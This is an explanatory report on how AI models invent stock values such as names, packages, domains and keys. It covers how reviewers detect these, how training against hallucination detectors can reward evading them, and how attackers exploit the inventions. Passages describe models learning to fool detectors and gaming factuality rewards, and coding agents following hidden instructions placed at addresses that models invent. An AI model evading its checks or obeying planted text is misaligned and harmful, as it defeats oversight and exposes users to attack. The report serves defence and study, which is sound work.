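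The evidence that the flaw was real was in the software's login check. The developer had written a fixed exception into it, so the tool accepted some requests that it should have checked. Google reported this to the vendor, which issued a patch. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes in using the exploit had probably hindered them.

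So the score was invented, but the flaw was real, and the attack might have failed for a reason unrelated to either. A defender who dismissed the script because of the score would have left the flaw open.

Machine-written comments can be accurate and help an investigator. In CANFAIL, malicious software that Google links to Russia, comments apparently written by a model correctly marked which blocks of code were never used. The analysts concluded that someone had requested this useless code to hide the harmful part.

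### Textbook attack strings in a log

A model that has to make up an attack log will probably use the short attack strings that security courses teach. A reviewer might therefore suspect that a log containing only these strings was made up.

Genuine logs also contain the same strings. Automated scanners send them to many websites because a vulnerable program's reaction is easy to recognise. Students try them after a lesson, and companies use them to test their own systems.

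Real attackers use ready-made tools too, rather than writing everything from scratch. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group that used Hexstrike and Strix, two AI tools for automated security testing, against a Japanese technology firm. It also describes a North Korean group that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check existing exploits. Google doesn't list the strings that either group used.

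If 90% of genuine monthly logs from public web servers contain at least one textbook attack string (an illustrative figure), the likelihood ratio for a match is at most about 1.1. A match is then almost as weak a sign of invented content as a reserved address in a manual.

The ratio should be higher for a system that no outsider can reach, since its genuine logs should seldom contain attack strings. But an intruder already inside the network could have sent such a string, and dismissing the entry as invented would be most dangerous in that case.

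An investigator can check whether an entry is genuine by looking for the same connection in a separate record, such as the firewall's log. An entry can be genuine even if the attack failed, because a web server also logs failed attempts. The server's response and the database's own log are better evidence of whether the attack succeeded.

### Invented crashes in reports to curl

Maintainers of open-source software have to make similar judgements about reports of security flaws. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it runs in up to 30 billion places. For years, the project paid people who found security flaws, from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one.

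Brockmeier (2026) reports in *Open source security in spite of AI* that Stenberg told a conference in February 2026 how he recognised AI-written reports. They were too polite, sometimes opening with an apology, and their English was perfect. They capitalised the main words of their titles, used bullet points everywhere and were too long. These are signs of machine writing, and an honest reporter who asked a chatbot to improve their English could produce all of them.

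Stenberg's favourite example of a false report arrived in May 2025. It described a new way to attack curl through HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol browsers use to fetch web pages. It included attack code and output from a debugger, a tool that shows a program's internal state when it crashes. According to *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), the function named in the report did not exist, the debugger session was made up and the crash did not happen. Even the contents of the processor's registers, which hold the values it is working on, were invented.

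A list of stock values would miss invented register contents, for example. Register contents are usually long strings of digits and letters that mean nothing to a casual reader, so invented ones can look as convincing as real ones. Searching curl's source code for the function works much better, as does running the attack to see whether anything crashes. Stenberg said he had still wasted far too much time on the report because he had little experience with such fabrications.

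He estimated that before AI, about one report in six described a real vulnerability. By early 2026, it was one in 20 or 30. He added a question about AI use to the submission form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. The project ended the payments at the start of February 2026.

### Official scores for flaws that did not exist

A fabricated report can do more harm once it enters an official catalogue. In July 2026, a new GitHub account published dozens of advisories about supposed flaws, many of them in SQLite, a widely used database program. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the catalogue, gave many of them CVE numbers, the standard identifiers for security flaws, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated several as critical.

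In *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, Berger (2026) tested six of the advisories on behalf of the security company JFrog. He compared each with the source code of the SQLite version it named, then ran its sample attack on that version with a tool that detects memory errors.

| What the source code showed | Official severity | Result of the sample attack |
|---|---|---|
| The named function entered SQLite only in 2025, after the version in question | 9.8 | Ran normally |
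| The supposed fix had changed nothing in the relevant file | 9.8 | SQLite rejected it as invalid |
| The cited lines held a comment and an unrelated instruction | 9.1 | Ran normally |
| The named function did not yet exist in that version | 8.8 | SQLite rejected it as malformed |
| The cited lines were 3555 and 3575, in a file of 2,706 lines | 7.5 | SQLite rejected it as malformed |
| The function was real but took a different number of arguments | 7.5 | Ran normally |

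None of the six attacks caused a memory error. Official databases had given high scores to flaws that did not exist, whereas the exploit that Google found had an invented score but a real flaw. A score is therefore poor evidence of whether a flaw is real unless somebody has examined the flaw itself. So is a CVE number, because it shows only that someone registered a claim.

Most of the invented details resembled real ones. Two of the functions exist in later versions of SQLite, so a reviewer who searched only the newest source code would have found them and might have trusted the advisory. A reviewer has to search the source code of the version that the advisory names.

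Some of the records also contained an actual placeholder, "n/a", in place of the vendor and product, and Berger lists empty product details among his warning signs. But in the discussion after Hipp's *Fake CVEs against SQLite* (2026), another participant explained that MITRE often enters "n/a" itself because the field can't be blank. If so, the placeholder came from MITRE, and many accurate records must contain it too.

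An AI detector was no better at separating true from false. Berger reports that all the advisories from the account seemed machine-written when he tested them with GPTZero. A wider audit of 55 advisories found that 54 were fabricated and one described a real bug. Treating "machine-written" as a warning of fabrication would have been correct for 98% of this batch, but only because nearly everything in it was false, and the label did not help find the real bug.

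Richard Hipp, SQLite's lead developer, wrote that a random sample had turned up no valid reports and that people could probably assume any new CVE against SQLite was fake. This was sensible advice while so many reports were arriving, but as a permanent rule it would lead people to dismiss the next real flaw. Coopersmith (2026) reported soon afterwards in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S* that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch. If the batch included the real bug, its entry was rejected too.

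### When every report is machine-written

By then the reports to curl had changed. Stenberg's blog post *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) dates the change to March 2026. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI, but 15% to 16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, about the same share as before the surge in fabricated reports. In a poll he called unscientific, maintainers of more than 25 other projects, including Firefox, Git and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. But the SQLite advisories show that fabrication had not stopped everywhere.

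The cause of the improvement is uncertain. Ending the payments removed one reason to send in worthless reports, though Stenberg's first impression in February was that this had made little difference. AI tools were also improving, and reporters had begun to include working demonstrations of the problems they described.

In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. He said that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI, and that he could still usually tell from their language and length. Those signs had become useless for judging accuracy, because the likelihood ratio of machine writing is exactly 1 if all true reports and all false ones are machine-written.

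Most of the remaining mistakes were about how serious a bug was. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent the project 45 supposed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers judged five to be vulnerabilities, 36 to be ordinary bugs, three not to be bugs at all and one to be completely wrong. So 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That figure is low partly because the project had recently decided to stop counting the most far-fetched cases as vulnerabilities.

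The fix recommended in the completely wrong finding would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that created the vulnerability the finding described.

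## How developers can use the signs, and how training erases them

A stock value is much easier to interpret when a developer has chosen it in advance. A company that uses a model to copy details from letters into a database can tell the model to write "UNKNOWN" wherever a detail is missing, and ordinary software can then find every gap. Genuine records hardly ever contain that word in a name or date field, so the search will raise almost no false alarms.

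### Placeholders as deliberate marks

The simplest mark is an empty field. In JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values, a field can hold the value null, which means that there is no value. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of how well models extract data from documents, distinguishes null from a field that is missing from the output. It counts a hallucination when the model supplies a value but the correct entry is null, and an omission when the model leaves out a field whose value is in the document.

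When a system rejects empty fields, a reserved placeholder is useful. For example, an email address ending in .invalid has the right format but can't reach anybody. *SO-Bench* (2025), which tests models on extracting data from images, tells them to put "#" in any required text field they can't fill. Its rule for fields with a fixed set of options is riskier, because the model must pick the first option unless the form specifies a default. If the options are "positive", "neutral" and "negative", every missing value becomes "positive" and looks like a real finding.

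Models don't always follow such instructions. The phone assistant that made up the passenger ID 123456789 had instructions to leave unknown fields empty. Correctly formatted output can also contain errors. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced valid JSON 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% of its responses were perfect.

### Forms with no room for "unknown"

Suppose a support ticket records a high-priority phone call from a customer who has been in touch three times before, and includes a note that the call wasn't transcribed. A model has to fill in the customer's mood. If the form accepts only "satisfied", "neutral" or "frustrated", the model can only give a valid answer by making one up. Adding "insufficient_evidence" as an option lets it give a valid answer that is also true.

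Usman (2026), in *PhantomFill*, measured the difference this makes. He showed 13 models 40 social-media posts with the number of likes and replies but none of the replies' text, then asked how people had reacted, varying only the format of the answer. The table shows how often six of the models invented a reaction.

| Model | Prose | Form with an "insufficient evidence" option | Form with required values |
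|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

The 100% rates in the last column are less surprising than they look, because a model could avoid inventing something only by departing from the form. Haiku departed from it in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it couldn't fill in the fields. The striking result is that GPT-5.5's rate fell from 100% to 0% when the form gained one more option.

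Usman concludes that the form itself causes hallucination, which is convincing for GPT-5.5 but much less so for most of the other models. Eight of the nine models with downloadable weights invented a reaction in at least 82% of trials even when answering in prose. The extra option didn't help them much, since all nine still invented one in 60% to 100% of trials. Usman also ran five of them with software that blocks any output the form doesn't allow. In about 200 trials, they never chose "unknown" for the main mood, the themes or the sample reaction, though they chose it 12 times for a less important field that asked how controversial the post was.

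In a second test with untranscribed support calls, GPT-5.5 invented the customer's mood in all 20 trials but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted any text, so the model wrote "no quote available" there. The invented moods were ordinary words such as "frustrated", which are correct in many other tickets. A list of stock values can't flag them, so the developer has to change the form instead.

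Changing the prompt may not be enough. In an earlier version of the task, an instruction not to guess people's feelings cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%. When the output had required fields, the same instruction made no difference for four of the six models tested, although Usman ran only ten trials per model.

Refusing to fill in a form can also cause problems, because software that expects JSON may crash when it receives a paragraph. In the support-call test, Opus returned valid JSON of its own design, with the status "insufficient_data" and a reason. A developer can build such a status field into the form.

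### Canary strings and document traps

Benchmark developers also plant strings, but to find out whether a model has trained on their test. *BetterBench* (2024), a guide to benchmark design, recommends putting a unique code, called a canary string, in all public files of test questions. Model developers can search their training data for the code and remove those files. If they don't, the model may later reproduce the code, showing that it was trained on the files. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting such training, the benchmark BIG-bench has a canary, but the widely used ARC, HellaSwag, MATH and MMLU do not.

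*AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, explains how to search a model's output for the test's 28-character canary. A program first looks for an exact copy, ignoring capitalization and extra spaces. It then compares each 28-character stretch of the output with the canary, using the same similarity formula as the checks on paper titles. A copy with one wrong character scores 96%.

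The threshold for a match has to be high because the first 22 characters are the benchmark's name, the word "canary" and two hyphens. A model that had never seen the files could guess those from the usual pattern and invent the last six, and its made-up canary would still be 79% similar to the real one. If the last six characters are random hexadecimal digits, however, a guess would match all of them only about once in 17 million attempts.

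Even an exact copy doesn't show where the model learned the string. The benchmark uses the same canary in its public files and in a private set of questions. Its developers argue that if a model whose makers never had access to the public files reproduces the canary, the private questions must have leaked. But the paper prints the canary too, so the model could have learned it there. A second canary, used only in the private set and never published, would be better evidence of a leak.

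Traps in documents follow the example of mapmakers, who have long added fictitious streets to their maps to catch people who copy them. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried this with books in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted a different machine-written sequence into each of thousands of out-of-copyright books, then added the books to the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters.

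The tester can check for a trap without the model writing it out, by measuring how well the model predicts the sequence and comparing the result with those for similar sequences that were not in its training data. Detection had an AUROC of 0.75 for 100-token traps repeated 1,000 times within a book, but the researchers could not detect traps repeated 100 times. A thousand copies add 100,000 tokens, about the length of an average book in the collection, so an author could hardly hide them in a single readable text. Meeus and colleagues suggest spreading copies over many documents, such as a newspaper's articles, or hiding them in web pages.

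Both methods test whether a model was trained on certain material. They can't show that a particular answer is invented, because a model that repeats a canary or a fictitious street from its training data is copying it.

The absence of a canary proves even less. *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models* (2026), a study of models trained on DNA sequences, warns that whoever prepares the data could filter out canaries that stand out. A developer might also delete every file containing a canary but keep copies of the same questions from other websites, so the model would see the test without the canary.

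### Banning a model's favourite names

Developers can also try to stop a model from using its defaults. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* tested this on 20 models, including versions of Gemma, Qwen, Llama, GPT and Gemini. Each model wrote about 200 stories under each of eight conditions, and every story had to include the same five elements, shown as pictures or words.

In one condition, the prompt listed the model's 20 most frequent names with an instruction not to use them. In another, a second model reviewed each story and requested changes if a name had come up too often. The most elaborate method kept a running count of names across all the stories. The model wrote each story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names to fill them. A program then rejected any set containing a name that made up 2% or more of earlier characters, unless all five sets contained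 one.

| Condition | Chance that two characters share a name | Characters with the most common name | English-story names found in US records |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 7.3% | 20.9% | 52.2% |
| Ban on 20 favourite names | 1.6% | 7.9% | 20.2% |
| Review by a second model | 1.0% | 5.0% | 37.7% |
| Running count | 0.4% | 2.6% | 43.7% |

The first two columns of figures leave out Llama 3.3 70B, which rarely named its characters unless it was given a restriction. A general instruction to avoid clichéd names had no reliable effect.

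Under the ban, the models repeated new names. Gemma 3 27B, which had used Tiber 68 times, used Hemlock 44 times and Fitzwilliam 36 times. Ministral 3 14B had used Elias 30 times and switched to Veyra, which it used 42 times. One version of Qwen 3.6 replaced Elara with Zog. The ban backfired with Llama, which began naming its characters and called 78 of them Zorvath and 73 Zephyrine.

The researchers call this the balloon effect and write that the new names concentrate "just as heavily" as the old ones. That is true of some models, but on average the chance of a shared name fell by more than three quarters. The running count worked better because it also caught new overused names as they emerged, but it used 3.3 times as many tokens. Most of its advantage came from asking for several sets of names, which cut the chance of a shared name to 0.8% even without the count.

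The ban made the old list of names useless but couldn't reduce invention, because fictional characters are invented whatever their names. The same applies to the decline of the name Elena Vasquez in newer Claude models, since every prompt in those tests asked for a made-up person. The replacement names may be easier to recognise once they are listed. Hardly any real person is called Zorvath, so that name should have a lower false alarm rate than Elias.

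A ban can do more harm with factual questions. In the earlier illustration, a model that lacked a contact address gave example.com 30% of the time and each of 70 real addresses 1% of the time. If the developer bans example.com and the model still has to answer, the probability of each real address rises to 0.01 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4%. The model guesses as often as before, but a list containing example.com now catches none of the guesses instead of 30%, and more messages will go to strangers.

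Removing the filler would reduce invention if the model learned to answer "I don't know" instead, as the models did when Kang and colleagues labelled unfamiliar questions that way. None of these studies tested whether banning a stock value from factual answers changes how often a model invents such answers.

### Training against a detector

Developers increasingly train models with rewards from a hallucination detector, which may have the same effect as banning a familiar filler. The detector's score can improve because the model invents less or because its inventions no longer look suspicious.

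In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to produce inventions that a detector would miss, in order to improve the detector. The detector judged each answer ten times, and the generator got a larger reward the less often the detector flagged the answer, but no reward if it never did. With this reward alone, the generator drifted towards truthful answers, which a good detector also doesn't flag, and none of the ten answers the researchers sampled was invented. They then gave the reward only if the correct answer was missing or the text contained a name that was not in the source, and penalised empty replies. After these changes, nine of ten sampled answers were invented.

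The detector needed these fresh examples. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 82.5 to 84.4 over two rounds in which the generator kept adapting. When the researchers trained it for just as long on inventions from an unchanging generator, its score reached 83.3 and then fell to 73.6.

A more common aim is to make the model itself more truthful. In *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Chundru and Biswas (2026) trained a very small Qwen model on pairs of faithful and false answers. Its hallucination rate, as measured by their detector, fell from 85.5% to 37.7%. But the detector was trained on the same collection of answers, and they acknowledge that this was not an independent test.

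On question answering, the detector also did almost as well without the source text (F1 of 0.96) as with it (0.97). It could apparently recognise most of the false answers, which ChatGPT had written for the benchmark, without checking them against the source. The Qwen model may therefore have learned to avoid answers that look like these, as well as or instead of avoiding false ones.

*Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026) tracked a detector's reward and the correctness of a model's revisions during training. The reward rose from about 0.14 to above 0.90, most sharply between steps 550 and 650. The share of revisions that made an answer more correct rose from about 30% to 58–62%, but reached that level soon after step 400. The later jump in reward may partly reflect answers that suited the detector, although changes in which answers the model revised could also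 explain it.

A model can also raise its score by changing how much it writes or what it writes about. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) first rewarded a model only for the share of its claims that evidence supported. That share rose by 24.7 percentage points, but the model's answers beat the original model's in only 43.5% of comparisons, partly because some facts were less relevant. Adding a reward for relevance kept most of the gain (23.1 points) and raised the win rate to 54.4%.

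Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained Llama-3.1-8B with this method and four others and gave all five resulting models the same tests. The retrained models almost never improved significantly on the untrained one. One method had the highest precision on biographies, 37% compared with 35% for the untrained model, because its answers had shrunk from an average of 12 supported claims to 0.4. The methods may work better at full scale, since Amatya and colleagues used a small model and less training than the original papers, but the rewards still favoured length, format or brevity over truth.

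The best evidence that a detector can keep working after such training comes from *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), which used probes on the activations of Google's Gemma-3-12B. When one set of probes flagged a claim, the model had to keep, retract or correct it, and a second set scored any retraction or correction. The scoring probes ran on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't earn a higher reward just by changing its own activations, though it could still change its wording.

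The whole system, which inserted corrections into the text and chose the best of 32 attempts at each, reduced hallucinations by 58%. On its own, the trained model hallucinated only 10% less than the original. It made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 and 63.6), so the drop did not come simply from making fewer claims.

The scoring probes chose corrections about as well from the trained model's activations as from the original model's. The flagging probes, which the training had not targeted, still caught 56% to 61% of hallucinations, and 85% to 88% of their flags were correct. These results are encouraging, but training lasted only 360 steps, and the same Gemini model labelled the probes' training data and graded the results. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the model might learn to evade the probes with further training.

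Detectability can change even when nobody trains for it. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, fine-tuned three small models on ordinary question answering. The efficient methods they mainly studied raised accuracy by at most 6.1 percentage points, but the AUROC of SelfCheckGPT rose by 0.14 in one set-up. Token-level uncertainty measures and probes changed less consistently. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) deliberately trains models so that semantic entropy reveals their errors more easily. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, although some versions did worse on one set of questions. Training can therefore make inventions easier to recognise as well as harder, so developers need to retest their detectors after every round.

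### Keeping a list useful

Each entry in a list should record the model, version, language and kind of request that produced it. Language matters because the overlap reported in the study of character names means that a model's 50 most common names in one language typically include only about nine of its top 50 in another. Old entries are still useful for checking old documents, so it's better to date them than to delete them.

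When a new version comes out, the developer can look for its defaults by asking questions whose answers are unavailable, as Usman did by withholding the replies. The requests should use the same forms and prompts as the real system. If a default appears in 5% of answers, it will appear five times on average in 100 independent requests, and the chance that it won't appear at all is 0.6%. With 30 requests, that chance is 21%.

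The list also needs to be tested on confirmed genuine records from the same kind of document. If none of 3,000 such records contains a listed value, the false alarm rate is probably below 0.1% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval). In the earlier example, with 50 invented records in 1,000 and a coverage of 20%, a rate below 0.1% would mean a precision of at least 91%.

Skipping this test can cause serious problems. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found that systems that remove or rewrite unsupported claims also edited 83.5% of the answers that human annotators had marked as clean. Deleting claims reduced measured hallucination the most, but the paper warns that a system can score arbitrarily well on such a measure by deleting more text.

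For the same reason, developers should not reward a model for avoiding the values on the list. That would reward any replacement, true or false, and penalise genuine uses of the same strings. Zolkepli reduced the second problem in speech recognition by including spoken stock phrases in the training data. It is safer to reward answers that match a record and honest statements that the information is missing. Developers can then keep the list out of training, so that a fall in matches is more likely to mean that the model is inventing less.

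## How adversaries can exploit or fake the signs

When a model keeps inventing the same value, a reviewer can list it as a warning sign, but an attacker can also predict it. If the value is a name anyone can register, the attacker can register it first and wait for the model to direct people to it. Other adversaries may try to defeat the check by removing stock values from a forgery or adding them to a genuine record.

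### Registering the packages that models invent

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are ready-made code they download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Installing a package can run its code. Neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload, so if a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can publish malicious code under that name. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

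In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often models invent package names. They tested 16 models on Python and 14 of them on JavaScript, with 19,200 prompts per language. Half the prompts came from Stack Overflow questions, and a model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The 576,000 code samples led to 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 440,445 (19.7%) named a package that was not in the registry, with 205,474 different names among them. The average rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models.

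The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A name that always comes back is the most useful to an attacker, and asking again would not expose it, because the model would repeat the same name. But the test repeated identical prompts, and real users word their requests differently.

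Few of the invented names looked like misspellings. Only 13.4% of the Python names were within two characters of a real one, and 48.6% differed by six or more. Since 81% of the names were each invented by only one model, a list based on one model would miss most of what another invents.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. All five models invented the same 104 names, and a list of just those names would have covered 42% of the invented mentions (2,699 of 6,363). It would probably cover less on new prompts, because Churilov picked the names from the same responses. An earlier version of the list also contained 26 names from correct code, where a package's internal name differed from its registry name.

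Churilov accidentally published the shared names in April 2026, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts attackers. By November, people had registered one of the 104 shared names and 24 of the 2,178 other invented names, about 1% of each group. With so few shared names, only a large effect would have been visible. At least one of the new packages had contained malware, but Churilov did not inspect most of the others, and researchers also reserve names to protect users. The models still suggested at least 23 names that had belonged to malicious packages before the registries removed them.

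### From experiments to incidents

The first demonstrations were harmless. The security researcher Bar Lanyado published a package called huggingface-cli, a name that models had invented. Aikido, a security company, reports that people downloaded it more than 30,000 times in three months, and that the Chinese technology company Alibaba copied the installation command into its own public instructions. In January 2026, Aikido's Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, a mixture of the real names jscodeshift and react-codemod. According to Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* (2026), AI agents had already spread the name to 237 code repositories and were still trying to install it every day.

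Xygeni describes a malicious package called unused-imports, which models suggested in place of the genuine eslint-plugin-unused-imports. The attacker may have taken the name from a model, but a person could also shorten the real name that way. The AI Incident Database records a related case in which Google's AI summary recommended a malicious package whose name an attacker, rather than the model, had invented to imitate a real one.

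Agents can also pick up unregistered names from documentation. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported that researchers had found unclaimed names in files that companies publish to guide AI agents, across 120 web domains. The researchers registered a package name that such documentation already cited. A large American company's coding agent contacted their server in less than an hour, according to The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026). Comparing the agent's command with the documentation would not have revealed the problem, because the two matched.

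### Why looking up the name is not enough

Checking that a package exists no longer protects users once an attacker has registered the name. The check can also fail without an attacker. Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of invented packages and found all four on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files. That package formats text tables and was last updated in 2012. The user needs tabula-py instead.

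A better check is whether the package is the right one. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) first look up the name on PyPI, then run a classifier on ten features of the name and the package's registry entry. In their tests, models run on a user's own computer invented package names in up to 10% of routine requests and in 40% to 73% of requests written to provoke inventions.

Other defences try to stop the model from inventing package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), adding retrieved information to the prompt cut the share of invented Python packages from 24.7% to 11.5%, averaged over eight models. Spracklen and colleagues reduced one DeepSeek model's rate from 16.1% to 2.7% by training it further on valid answers, but the share of programming problems it solved fell from 51.4% to 25.3%. *PackMonitor* (2026) blocks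 invented names while the model is writing. Any method that relies on the registry for its list of valid names will accept an attacker's package once it is registered, unless the list predates the attack.

The same weakness affects training. Churilov cites a method that teaches models to avoid names missing from the registry. Its developers acknowledge that an attacker could register a name beforehand, which would teach the model to use it instead, and they call this oracle poisoning. Registration of invented names is documented, but poisoning a model's training this way is so far only a possibility.

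### Invented repositories and web addresses

A coding assistant given only a project's name has to work out which GitHub account holds it. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, found that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recent popular projects. The researchers then placed hidden instructions at predictable wrong addresses. Coding assistants downloaded the false project and followed the instructions in 20% to 65% of attempts, depending on the assistant. These were demonstrations with 20 attempts each, not attacks on the public. Users can avoid this error by giving the project's full address.

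Models invent website addresses too. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, asked two small commercial models about services from 913 brands. Unit 42 reported in *Phantom Squatting* (June 2026) that its 685,339 prompts produced 2.1 million different addresses, 37% of which led nowhere. This rate isn't typical, because Unit 42 wrote prompts that exploited known weaknesses of models.

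The report estimates that the addresses contained about 250,000 unregistered domains (a domain is the part of an address that someone can buy). But in its own breakdown, only about 87,630 addresses had an entirely unregistered domain. That is too few to contain 250,000 different domains, so at least one of the figures or definitions is wrong.

Unit 42 put the unregistered domains on a watch list. In one case, both models had invented addresses on a domain that resembled a postal service's online marketplace. Somebody registered the domain 23 days later and used it to steal payment details. In another case, somebody registered the domain 51 days later and used it to offer a malicious phone app.

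These cases show that a watch list can give early warning, but they don't show that the attackers got the names from a model. One attacker used an AI coding assistant to build the fake site, but we can't tell from that who chose its address. Criminals have long combined brand names with words such as "login" or "business", and one had registered a listed domain, which imitated a bank in the United Arab Emirates, 11 months before Unit 42's system produced it. A fair test would compare how often people register these domains with how often they register equally plausible ones that the models had not suggested. A company can still protect itself by registering the domains that models are most likely to invent, or by watching for someone else to register them.

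### Guessing the secrets in AI-written software

Many web applications give each user a token, a piece of text that states who the user is and what they may do. The application signs the token with a secret key to prevent changes. Anyone who guesses the key can create a valid token that gives them an administrator's powers.

An attacker may guess a model's default key on the first try, whereas a random 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible values, far too many to try. A researcher at the security company Invicti had models write 20,656 web applications and found the string "supersecretkey" in 1,182 of them (5.7%), though not necessarily always as the signing key (*Security issues in vibe-coded web applications*, 2025). The most common strings differed between models, so an attacker who knows which model wrote an application has fewer to try. Many applications also came with a ready-made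 login, such as user@example.com with the password "password123", which works even though the email address is a reserved placeholder.

Nobody had deployed these applications, and a careful developer would replace the keys before doing so. AppSec Adventures' *How Researchers Uncovered Vulnerabilities in Vibe-Coded Apps* (2025) summarises a survey of deployed software by the security company Escape, which found 400 exposed secrets in more than 5,600 applications built on AI platforms. Outsiders can read an exposed secret, but it may still be random, so the figure doesn't show how many applications have a key that somebody could guess.

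Irregular's searches showed that invented passwords reach public code. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, examined 34 million passwords from GitHub using Markov chains, which estimate how likely each character is after the ones before it. In tests on passwords of known origin, this method identified the right model 55% of the time. SecuritySenses' *The Research Behind Of Detecting And Attributing LLM-Generated Passwords* puts the number of likely model-made passwords on GitHub at 28,000. If they all came from the 34 million, they make up less than 0.1% of that set, and even a 0.01% false alarm rate would account for about 3,400 of them.

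Software should create a random key during installation and refuse to start with a known default. Developers should also ask coding agents for this explicitly. Irregular found that agents often generated passwords securely when asked to set up a "secure" database server, but sometimes made one up when asked for a server and then an administrator account. Invicti has added common default keys and logins to its security scanner, so defenders can try the same guesses as attackers.

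### Removing and planting stock values

A forger who knows that reviewers search for stock values can search for them first. Replacing John Smith with a less common name and example.com with an ordinary domain takes minutes, and a model can do it on request. Successful replacements would be hard to count because a search for stock values would miss them. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, a model learned to evade a detector, which makes this tactic plausible but isn't a documented case of a forger cleaning a document. Reviewers can counter the tactic by looking up the person or website, since a more realistic name can still be invented.

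An adversary could also do the reverse and add placeholders to a genuine record so that a reviewer dismisses it. An employee could change the names in an embarrassing report. An intruder might not need access to the record, because if they enter a textbook name in a form, the system's log will contain that name and still be accurate. This too is possible rather than documented, although placeholders do get into accurate records by accident, as with the "n/a" fields in the catalogue of security flaws. A signed copy made at the time can expose later changes, but an investigator needs a second record to show that the name was already false when the intruder entered it.

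Someone can also use these signs to discredit a true document without changing it. For example, a company might answer a complaint signed by Marcus Chen by saying that chatbots often use that name. This is a hypothetical misuse of the research on default names. The accusation has little force unless someone has searched for the person, because real people have that name. A reviewer should ask the company whether it has checked its customer records.

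Secret scanners, which search code for passwords and keys left there by mistake, create another opportunity because they have to ignore sample values to avoid flagging every copy of a manual. *WildCode Revisited* (2025) shows how large the problem is. An initial search of conversations between programmers and chatbots found apparent secrets in 1,380 of them. The researchers trained a classifier on artificial examples to separate placeholders from real secrets. They also inspected 209 conversations by hand and found real secrets in 111.

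If a scanner ignores every string that contains "example", someone could hide a working password by including that word. The study did not examine whether anyone has done this deliberately. The exemption can also fail without an adversary. A classifier that learns to recognise real secrets by their randomness may dismiss easily guessed keys, such as "supersecretkey", as placeholders, even when they protect live applications.

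Scanners can reduce this risk by exempting only exact published samples, such as the access key in the AWS manuals. If the last seven characters of a key are random capital letters and digits, they will spell EXAMPLE about once in 78 billion keys, so exempting an exact sample will almost never hide a real key. The owner can also test whether a suspicious credential still works.

### How manipulation changes the likelihood ratio

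Removal lowers coverage, because fewer invented records carry a stock value. Planting raises the false alarm rate, because more genuine records do. Suppose that forgers clean a share r of the invented records that would have contained a stock value, and that someone adds one to a share p of the genuine records, chosen at random. Then

likelihood ratio = coverage × (1 − r) ÷ (false alarm rate + p × (1 − false alarm rate))

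The table applies this to the earlier example, in which 50 of 1,000 records are invented, coverage is 20% and the false alarm rate is 1%. The manipulation rates are also illustrative.

| Manipulation | Coverage | False alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | 20 | 51% |
| Forgers clean 90% of the records a list would catch | 2% | 1% | 2 | 9.5% |
| Someone plants stock values in 5% of genuine records | 20% | 5.95% | 3.4 | 15% |
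| Both | 2% | 5.95% | 0.34 | 1.7% |

With both kinds of manipulation, the ratio falls below 1. A stock value then makes it more likely that the record is genuine, and a reviewer who trusts the list will dismiss mostly genuine records.

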